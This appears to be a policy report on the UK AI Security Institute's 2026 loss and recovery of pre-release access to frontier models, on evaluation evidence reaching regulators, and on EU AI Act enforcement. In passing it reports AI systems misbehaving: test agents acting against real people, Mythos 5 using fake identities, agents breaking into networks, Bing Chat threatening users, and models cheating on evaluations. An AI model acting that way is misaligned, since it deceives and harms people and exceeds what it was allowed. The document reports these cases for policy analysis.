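On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners, and for the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

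Anthropic is unlikely to have withheld Mythos 5.1 in retaliation for AISI's earlier findings, since it kept the model from every organisation outside the United States. In August AISI had reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the institute had found Mythos 5 using fake identities. A company might well hesitate to give the same testers its next model after such findings, but IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic did not link them to its decision.

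AISI could not have run all its usual tests in any case. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most evaluation work only around 1 October. For most of September, then, AISI lacked both Mythos 5.1, which depended on others, and the safeguards it wanted for its most dangerous tests, which were its own responsibility.

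Parliament was having trouble getting answers from AISI at the same time. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply and was then offered a date when members were away. In a letter to Byrne published later that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

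His letter is the strongest evidence about the missing model, because he signed it and Anthropic's announcement agrees with it. The evidence for a wider restriction is weaker. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were anonymous, as was the British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

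A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested Astra before its release that same month, and Mythos and Fable earlier in the year, so the claim can be true only if American testers had finished testing each model first. If so, the policy was not new, and the change in September was either in how long the American review took or in whether Britain could test the model before release. The public statements do not settle this.

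On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government and developers to "retain access" to models before release. He mentioned discussions at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, called the result a reversal of American policy. But Narayan spoke of retaining access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of it.

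Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His speech therefore did not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI could test the current generation of models, but that does not guarantee access to the next one.

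The evidence on OpenAI's models is now better. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so it evidently still gets more access from OpenAI than customers do. It plans to test other companies' models on the same network.

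The test also shows what a government gains from this access. AISI had spent five months building the network, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI called the results a floor for what the models can do. That is probably right overall, since better tools and larger budgets could improve the results. But the test was easier than a real attack because a router fault let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and there were no human defenders.

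### What losing access costs

An institute without early access can still test most models once they are on sale, though usually with the safeguards on, and it can test open-weight models without asking anyone. Judging by AISI's own comparison of their hacking skills, open models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If AISI lost all access to closed models, it could still test open ones to learn roughly what the best closed models had been able to do that much earlier.

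Four to seven months is a long delay at the current rate of progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's estimate that, by February, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete alone was doubling in under five months. If it doubles every five months, then after that delay the best closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as the ones AISI can measure. The gap would be larger if progress has sped up since February, as AISI believes.

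The September episode also suggests that AISI is more likely than it seemed to lose access to several companies' models at once. Suppose AISI receives nine out of ten new models from each of two developers. If the developers decide independently, AISI will miss both companies' latest models only about 1 per cent of the time. But one request from Washington could lead both to withhold their models, and nearly all of the most capable models come from American companies. Adding a third or fourth American developer to the agreements gives little protection against such a request.

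### Should the testers also be regulators?

AISI's supporters want to keep it apart from regulators partly because a company may show a technical institute a fault that it would hide from a body able to fine it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that mishandles their secrets or shares them too widely, and that an institute without legal powers may not know what to ask for. Separation also lets the institute's scientists publish a worrying result while it is still uncertain and describe it that way, whereas a regulator's scientists would have to expect a company's lawyers to contest it.

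The early record seems to support this. By the time AISI had evaluated 16 models, the EU AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations. In spring 2026, AISI had tested Mythos while the Commission was still asking for access. But AISI was also older and better staffed. Thurnherr and colleagues noted in 2025 that the AI Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The AI Office's powers over developers had also not yet taken effect, so companies could refuse it as freely as they could refuse AISI. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the AI Office being a regulator and how much from AISI's greater age and expertise.

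The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Parliament to end the voluntary system. It argues that testing means little unless someone can keep an unsafe product off the market, and it compares AISI to a medicines tester that works to the drug company's standards and cannot refuse approval. It wants to give AISI and sector regulators the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block or withdraw unsafe products. In August 2025 it proposed tests for a British AI bill. These include who decides what "safe" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

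The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for involving sector regulators because testing a model by itself has limits. If a bank uses a frontier model to decide which payments look fraudulent, AISI can find out whether the model is easy to trick, but it does not know how often the bank's staff overrule the model or what happens to a customer whose rent payment is stopped. A financial regulator can find that out. The British government already says that existing regulators will regulate AI and that AISI's findings will inform them, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. The Institute would go further and have AISI develop tests with those regulators for particular uses.

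The events of September support neither position well. Good relations with Anthropic did not preserve AISI's access, and Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation. If separation is valuable because it lets companies speak frankly to the scientists, it achieved little here. But the restriction seems to have come from Washington, so it cannot be blamed on separation.

A British statute might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 either. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would have put Anthropic's British sales of its other Claude models at risk, giving the company a strong reason to press Washington for permission. But if Washington had backed its request with an export ban like the one in June, Anthropic would have had to break either American or British law, and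 it would almost certainly have obeyed Washington, which could shut it down.

The statute would have been more useful in 2024. Some developers reportedly withheld their models that year, and no foreign government is known to have prevented them from sharing, so they would have had little excuse for not complying with a legal duty to provide access. The statute could also have required developers to hand over the training data and documents that AISI did not usually get. The case for legal powers is therefore good when a company chooses to withhold access, but weaker when its home government prevents it from giving access.

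Britain could also give AISI the power to obtain evidence but not to punish. Transport accident investigators work this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and witnesses but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, decisions it leaves to the FAA. AISI could have a legal right of access to models and documents, while a sector regulator decided what to do about its findings. This would keep scientists out of enforcement, and they would no longer need a company's permission for access.

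Companies would be less frank under this design than they are now, because they would know that a regulator might act on what AISI found. Their lawyers might also read the duty narrowly, and the companies might then stop volunteering anything beyond it. Parliament could reduce the problem by having AISI pass on only findings of serious danger. The design also falls short of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wants, because AISI itself could not block a release. But deciding whether to block a release means weighing its benefits against its dangers, and testers have no special competence in that.

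Funding would be another obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that established safety regulators typically cost more than 100 million pounds a year to run well, and that regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power it requires. Associated Press figures imply that AISI has about 80 million dollars. The Institute suggests a levy on industry, like those in medicines and finance.

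Britain's government has so far put more effort into agreements with other countries than into new powers for AISI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he wanted the G20 countries to agree an AI compact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter in which AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. One of his principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he offered AISI's expertise for these checks and, two months after the September episode, was still asking companies to be transparent.

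### What institutes share with one another

A country that cannot get access to a model to test it might hope to get the results from an institute that can. In November 2024, institutes from several countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes decide what is appropriate to share by asking whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or misuse it. These two questions divide the information roughly as follows.

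| What Thurnherr would do | Kinds of information | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute | Other institutes avoid repeating work, and a leak does little harm |
| Decide case by case | Results for released models, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts | Developers may object, and methods that bring out dangerous abilities could help an attacker |
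| Keep from the network, perhaps share with a close ally | Unreleased models and their results, model weights and other trade secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers | A leak could help rivals or hostile states and cost the institute its access |

The last row is what a government most needs to prepare for a new model. A member of the network without its own access would learn how to test the model but get the results only after release, if at all. Thurnherr's advice is sensible for an institute that depends on developers' trust, and she expects the advice to change if institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. Until then, an institute that relies on voluntary access can share only limited information with the others.

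Thurnherr grouped Britain with the United States as countries that have frontier companies and decide what to share with others. In September, however, the White House reportedly put Britain among the countries that had to wait for access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but belongs to an American company, and AISI has no models of comparable importance to offer in exchange. AISI can offer expertise, which may be why American officials had an interest in restoring its access.

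Sharing results with the EU raises the problem of separation again. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that AISI and the AI Office could test released models together and agree on how to interpret the results, but should work separately when a test involves a company's secrets. If AISI passed on a confidential result, a company that had been open with AISI could face an investigation by the AI Office and would probably be less open next time.

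The international network has since dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits members that no longer call themselves safety institutes, and it probably makes membership easier for an American administration that removed "safety" from its own institute's name. It also describes the part of the work that members can share most freely. For example, the network's July guidance on automated tests belongs in the first row of the table, because members can publish good statistical practice without a developer's approval.

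Common methods are useful even without shared access. If two institutes test the same released model in the same way, a government can compare their results and notice when one has made a mistake. But Thurnherr warns that if all institutes adopt one method, they may all miss the same danger. A network focused on measurement also has less reason to discuss how governments should respond to alarming results, and the change of name that made cooperation easier may have made that discussion harder to start.

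Britain has looked for partners other than the United States, this network's most powerful member. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as countries to work with on AI security. Together the four have more evaluators than Britain alone, but none of them controls the leading closed models. A company that wants to sell to their combined market of about 260 million people would have more reason to agree to testing if all four demanded it. But France and Germany would have to act partly through the EU, which already has its own powers, and even a joint demand could not make a company break an American export ban.

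## When does scientific evidence change rules?

A government can gain access to a model, receive a sound evaluation of it and still leave its rules unchanged. Researchers have mostly studied why this happens in environmental and food policy, where regulators have relied on scientists for decades. In an influential 2003 paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that evidence is more likely to affect decisions when the people who might use it find it credible, salient and legitimate.

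### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Evidence is credible to people who think it meets scientific standards. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time to affect it. It is legitimate if they think the people who produced it worked fairly and considered everyone's interests. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they judge credibility partly by which experts took part and whether those experts have been right before.

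Two audiences can judge the same evidence differently. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a state groundwater survey. State officials trust it because the state's best geologists did the work and other scientists reviewed it. Local landowners distrust it because they think the geologists don't understand conditions on their land.

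The team reviewed earlier research, held workshops with scientists and decision makers, and compared cases in four fields: water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers wanted to know what would happen to their shrinking aquifer if the authorities capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists built a model to answer those questions but kept control of their methods and had other scientists review the work. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser passed information between the two sides. Several water districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s, they wanted to limit pumping but lacked evidence that would convince their residents.

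Cash and colleagues found that people often ignore evidence that is weak in one attribute, even when it is strong in the other two. Improving one can also weaken another. When officials help to plan a study, it becomes more relevant to their decisions, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the results. Excluding officials avoids that suspicion, but the study may then fail to answer the questions they have. Crop breeders, for example, excluded farmers so that they could standardise their trials, and produced varieties that suited neither local conditions nor the farmers' tastes.

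AI evaluators face the same choice between working with others and working alone. If a developer helps design a test, the developer will find it harder to call the result unfair, but critics may think the developer made the test easy. If the evaluator works alone, it may measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, when a bank regulator needs to know whether the model can get past fraud checks.

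The three attributes do not always conflict. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, scientists estimated their size using catches from offshore fleets but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's falling catches. Including the inshore fishermen would have made the process fairer and would probably have made the estimates more accurate.

The theory is better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Cash and colleagues studied a small number of cases and did not measure how much credibility, salience or legitimacy evidence needs. They also acknowledge that they have no formula for balancing the three. If officials ignore a report, anyone can say afterwards that it lacked one of these qualities.

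### Science made for regulators

Credibility is especially hard to earn when a regulator must act before scientists agree. Jasanoff uses the term "regulatory science" for knowledge produced to serve policy, which has to meet different standards from research science. Researchers can leave a question open until others have repeated the work, but a regulator often has to choose between competing answers by a deadline and then defend its choice in court.

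Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, shows how this affected the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the 1970s, Congress told the agency to prevent harm as well as clean up pollution, so the EPA had to restrict chemicals before anyone had proved that they caused cancer in people. A federal appeals court ruled in 1976 that the EPA did not need certainty to act. The agency relied heavily on animal experiments, which required assumptions about how far results in rats apply to people and how far effects at high doses apply to low ones.

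Pesticide makers challenged these assumptions in court, and the EPA responded by spelling them out. In 1972 it listed seven principles for identifying carcinogens. By 1975 it had listed 17, and in 1985 a White House science office listed 31. Each explicit assumption gave opponents something new to attack. By the mid-1980s, people's scientific views on cancer risk closely matched their environmental politics.

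AI evaluators should expect similar treatment when they state the limits of their findings, because a developer's lawyers will read those limits too. Evaluators should still state the limits, because a regulator that hid its assumptions would be in a worse position once an opponent found them.

The EPA recovered some authority by sending its work to a Science Advisory Board of outside experts. In 1990 the board published a study that ranked environmental problems by risk. The board openly acknowledged that subjective values would always influence such rankings, but the study was widely accepted as scientific, largely because independent scientists had produced it. Jasanoff concludes that scientists, officials and interest groups negotiate the boundary between science and policy, partly by deciding who gets to advise. The thresholds in AI developers' safety policies also mix science and policy.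 Measuring how well a model performs on a hacking test is a technical task, but whoever decides what score is too dangerous is choosing how much risk other people must accept.

Some bodies specialise in working across this boundary. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) call them "boundary organisations" in their *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. They serve and answer to both scientists and politicians, so they have a reason to keep their work scientifically sound and politically useful. The Nebraska adviser was in this position because a locally elected board hired him but he also answered to a university department.

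The Health Effects Institute is a larger example. The EPA and the car industry founded it in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and they fund it jointly. Jasanoff describes how its advisory panels and review procedures keep both funders at a distance from the research. In 1997 the EPA tightened limits on fine particles, relying partly on a Harvard study that linked the particles to early deaths. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The Institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data privately, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results.

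An equivalent for AI could check evidence that developers redact from evaluators' reports, but neither METR nor AISI is set up to answer to both governments and developers.

### What reassurance cost Britain

In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The agriculture ministry was responsible for supporting farmers, and it shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. In February 1989 a group of outside scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that the disease was very unlikely to affect people, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if that assessment was wrong.

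Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990, after vets found a similar disease in a cat, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, most likely because of exposure to BSE. The EU banned exports of British beef a week later. The human disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

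A public inquiry into BSE led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the British government had not lied, because it had believed the risk to people was remote. But it had been so anxious to avoid alarm that it did not tell the public about the possible danger, and people felt betrayed when they learned of it. The reassurance also weakened enforcement of the 1989 ban on the riskiest cattle parts in human food, because the people who had to enforce it did not know how much might depend on it, and many were careless.

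Governments responded by changing who gives advice. In 2000 Britain moved food safety from the ministry that promoted farming to a new Food Standards Agency. The EU went further by separating risk assessment from risk management. Since 2002 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed how dangerous something is, while the European Commission and member states decide what to do about it. Jasanoff notes that the US National Research Council had recommended a clearer distinction between the two in 1983 but opposed giving assessment to a new central body.

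Separation alone would not have prevented the original mistake. Southwood's group was already outside the ministry and had stated the uncertainty. Ministers caused much of the damage by turning a provisional judgement into a promise, and the scientists had no strong public voice to correct them. An AI institute therefore needs the right to publish its findings and to contradict a minister who overstates them. This matters most for clean results, because "we found no dangerous capability" can easily become "the model is safe" in a press release.

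### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Although EFSA is separate from the politicians, it still became involved in a dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

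The two bodies asked partly different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and its categories show how strong the evidence is, not how likely people are to become ill. EFSA had to advise whether glyphosate was safe enough to approve for use on crops. It concentrated on glyphosate itself, whereas IARC also considered studies of the products farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. But the different questions explain only part of the disagreement, because EFSA also judged whether glyphosate could cause cancer and reached a different answer.

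They also used different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies. EFSA also used unpublished ones that manufacturers had commissioned to meet legal requirements. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared IARC with the EPA, which, like EFSA, found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. In 2019 he reported that 99 per cent of the unpublished industry studies in the EPA's main tables had found no genetic damage, while about 70 per cent of the published studies in IARC's tables had found some. Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing glyphosate's manufacturer. The gap doesn't prove that the industry studies were biased, since more of the published studies tested the finished products, and journals may prefer studies that find an effect. But nobody outside the agencies could investigate properly while the industry studies were secret.

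Even when IARC and EFSA used the same animal experiments, they sometimes interpreted them differently. IARC gave more weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while EFSA gave more weight to whether any one group of treated animals clearly differed from the untreated group, and to how often such tumours occur in untreated animals in other experiments. Institutional separation could not remove these disagreements among experts.

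In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition that asked the EU to ban glyphosate and to have public authorities commission the safety studies. The EU did neither, and in 2023 the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. But the EU changed its rules on evidence. In 2019 its General Court ordered the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to release secret studies. A law that took effect in 2021 requires companies to notify EFSA when they commission a study, so they can no longer drop a study with a bad result without EFSA knowing. EFSA also publishes the studies that companies submit.

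A regulator that receives conflicting AI evaluations should first compare what each evaluator tested and what evidence it used. For example, METR may have seen a model's internal records while another evaluator saw only the public product, so both could be right. The EU's notification rule is also a precedent for registering AI tests with a regulator before they begin.

### The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

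The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with disagreement by involving governments. Its scientists review published research and write reports of thousands of pages. Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and every government has to accept the wording. The scientists attend and can reject any wording that the full report does not support.

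This gives the summary unusual legitimacy, because a government cannot easily dismiss words it has approved. But governments can also remove facts they dislike. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped write a chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of his section of the summary because at least one government objected to each part. The full chapter kept the material, but far fewer people read the chapter than the summary.

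Governments may not act on scientific findings even after approving them. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped UN climate talks from formally welcoming the report.

The nearest equivalent for AI gives governments much less control. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised them, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

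| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN bodies founded it in 1988; it has 195 member governments | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit requested it; Britain commissioned it |
| Authorship | Hundreds of volunteer scientists, mostly nominated by governments | More than 100 independent experts under one chair, Yoshua Bengio |
| Government role | Governments review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Governments' nominees give technical feedback only |
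| Speed | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between | An interim report in May 2024, then full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Recommendations | It may compare policies but not prescribe one | It may not endorse a particular policy or form of regulation |

Speed is the main advantage of the AI report's design. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly, and the February edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An assessment that took five years would describe models no longer in use. But governments have not committed themselves to anything in the AI report, so they can ignore it more easily than an IPCC summary.

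The report's legitimacy also depends more on a single country, Britain, which commissioned it and houses its secretariat at AISI. AISI publishes its own evaluations, so a government that distrusts Britain might wonder whether the report gives them too much weight. The authors' independence partly addresses this concern. Cash and colleagues describe how developing countries questioned the IPCC's fairness in its early years because too few of their scientists took part. The AI report's advisory panel includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya, which may help the report avoid the same complaint.

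The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives technical advice but states that it does not endorse any regulatory approach. This neutrality is hard to maintain in practice. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the report as recommending that several risk management methods be used together. When a report finds that one safeguard often fails and that several work better, most readers will take the finding as advice. As Jasanoff found at the EPA, the boundary between science and policy depends partly on what the audience accepts as science.

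The IPCC and the AI report review what is known in general and don't cover what a regulator should do about a particular model, so they are more useful for deciding whether to have a law than for applying one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, help researchers reach consensus. That could bring in many more experts, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference, so NeurIPS might have trouble appearing independent.

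### Should AI rules wait for better evidence?

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other researchers argued that governments should make heavy policy commitments only to address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

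Waiting to legislate can be sensible. A law aimed at the wrong danger imposes costs without making anyone safer, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws. Evaluators still disagree about basic questions, such as how to score a model that cheats.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from getting it, because developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so harms that emerge slowly across society get less attention than a model's benchmark score.

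Casper and colleagues also point out that companies facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change called for more research to delay those rules. They set 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also report that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice-president at Meta, had business ties that their article did not disclose.

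The comparison shows that demands for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that these demands are one. Honest and dishonest people can both say that the evidence is weak, and sometimes they are right. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one group. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article more sceptically, but they don't refute it.

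Their argument about incentives is more persuasive. Lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent in court could use the documents against them. A developer with no duty to record risks therefore has a reason not to, and the evidence a government is waiting for may never be written down.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

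The paper proposes 15 goals for rules that would generate evidence. Developers would register their most advanced models, even those used only internally, and document their computing power, security and risk assessments. They would commission independent assessments and report serious incidents. Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully or partly met 14 of the 15 goals. Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up an AI institute.

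Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat process rules as cheap. Registering a model takes little more than paperwork, but an independent assessment costs a developer much more. They answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on their list. That is a fair reply for those companies, but it does not show that a smaller developer could afford to do the same.

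Glyphosate also shows that a rule can produce a lot of evidence without settling a dispute. European law already required manufacturers to supply safety studies, but the manufacturers commissioned the studies themselves and the public could not read them. Casper and colleagues' goals of independent assessment and public documents are therefore more important than their goals that only require developers to keep records.

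The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani, Li and others argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. That September, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

They still disagree about how much evidence would justify a substantive rule. Unless governments settle that in advance, opponents can answer each new finding by asking for another. In 2024 Bommasani and his co-authors suggested a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions, but Casper and colleagues dismissed it as too vague to use. A government could make it more useful by stating, for example, that it will require developers to delay a release if two independent evaluators show that the model can take over a defended company network. Developers would then know the standard before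 they trained the model, and evaluators would know which result the government needed.

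## By what legal routes do evaluation findings reach regulators?

A government that announces in advance which result would justify a delay also needs a law that brings the result to officials and tells them what they may do with it. Such laws can use a finding in four ways. Take the finding that an unreleased model took over a company network in 6 of 20 attempts:

- *Disclosure.* The developer has to publish the result or send it to a public body. Nothing else need follow.
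- *Trigger for a duty.* The result obliges somebody to act, for instance by repeating the test or strengthening the model's safeguards.
- *Evidence of compliance.* The developer uses the test to show a regulator or a court that it took the care the law requires.
- *Ground for a sanction.* An authority relies on the result to fine the developer or keep the model off the market.

One finding can serve all four purposes, though some purposes need stronger evidence than others. Six successes are ample reason to repeat a test, but an authority that fined the developer would have to defend the test in court.

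### How a finding moves through EU law

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes how EU member states and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

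*Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also document its attempts to attack the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article does not require an outside evaluator.

That requirement comes from the Code of Practice. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until an EU technical standard replaces it, and a developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

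- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions leave the developer considerable discretion. For the first, the developer's own tests will largely determine whether a new model seems as safe as an old one. The second is easy to meet while so few organisations can test frontier models. But a developer that uses either exception must justify it in the model report it sends to the AI Office, so officials can at least see how often developers use them. The report must also include any available reports by outside evaluators, though the public may get only a summary.

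If the AI Office doubts what it reads, it can demand documents under Article 91 and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. Under Article 92, it may then evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. According to the European Commission's text, the Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, but only if the documents are "insufficient". It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without first asking for documents.

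*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the Commission may demand, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation's entry into force to 10 August 2026. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would show what the Commission's testers did, which would keep the testers' questions out of the next model's training data.

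On paper, the Commission can demand something close to the employee-like access that Altman promised outside evaluators and that OpenAI has not fully granted. But the regulation is about access to the model, so the Commission would have to request documents to get the staff messages that Von Arx wanted evaluators to read.

When the Commission appoints independent experts to test a model, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with OpenAI, which would count against them even if the Commission wanted them to test a Google model. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with such ties, which is sensible because doing so would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. The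 developer can object to an expert but cannot choose a replacement.

#### Alerts from the scientific panel

An outside finding can enter this process through the AI Act's scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts on renewable 24-month terms. Under *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must state the facts and reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority vote to send one.

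Suppose METR shows the panel its finding of 6 successes in 20. If the panel issues an alert, the AI Office can open an evaluation of the model without first finding the developer's documents inadequate. The alert is a weak trigger, because under the law the Commission "may" act on it but doesn't have to. The only firm duty is to inform the board of member states.

The panel also has some of the ties that worry critics of private evaluators. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which is working inside OpenAI. Members publish declarations of interest, and a majority vote limits what any one of them can do. An alert about OpenAI would still be more convincing if Hobbhahn took no part in it.

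#### Measures and fines

The Commission can use Article 93 to request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the Act's rules, giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access, or ignoring a requested measure. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros.

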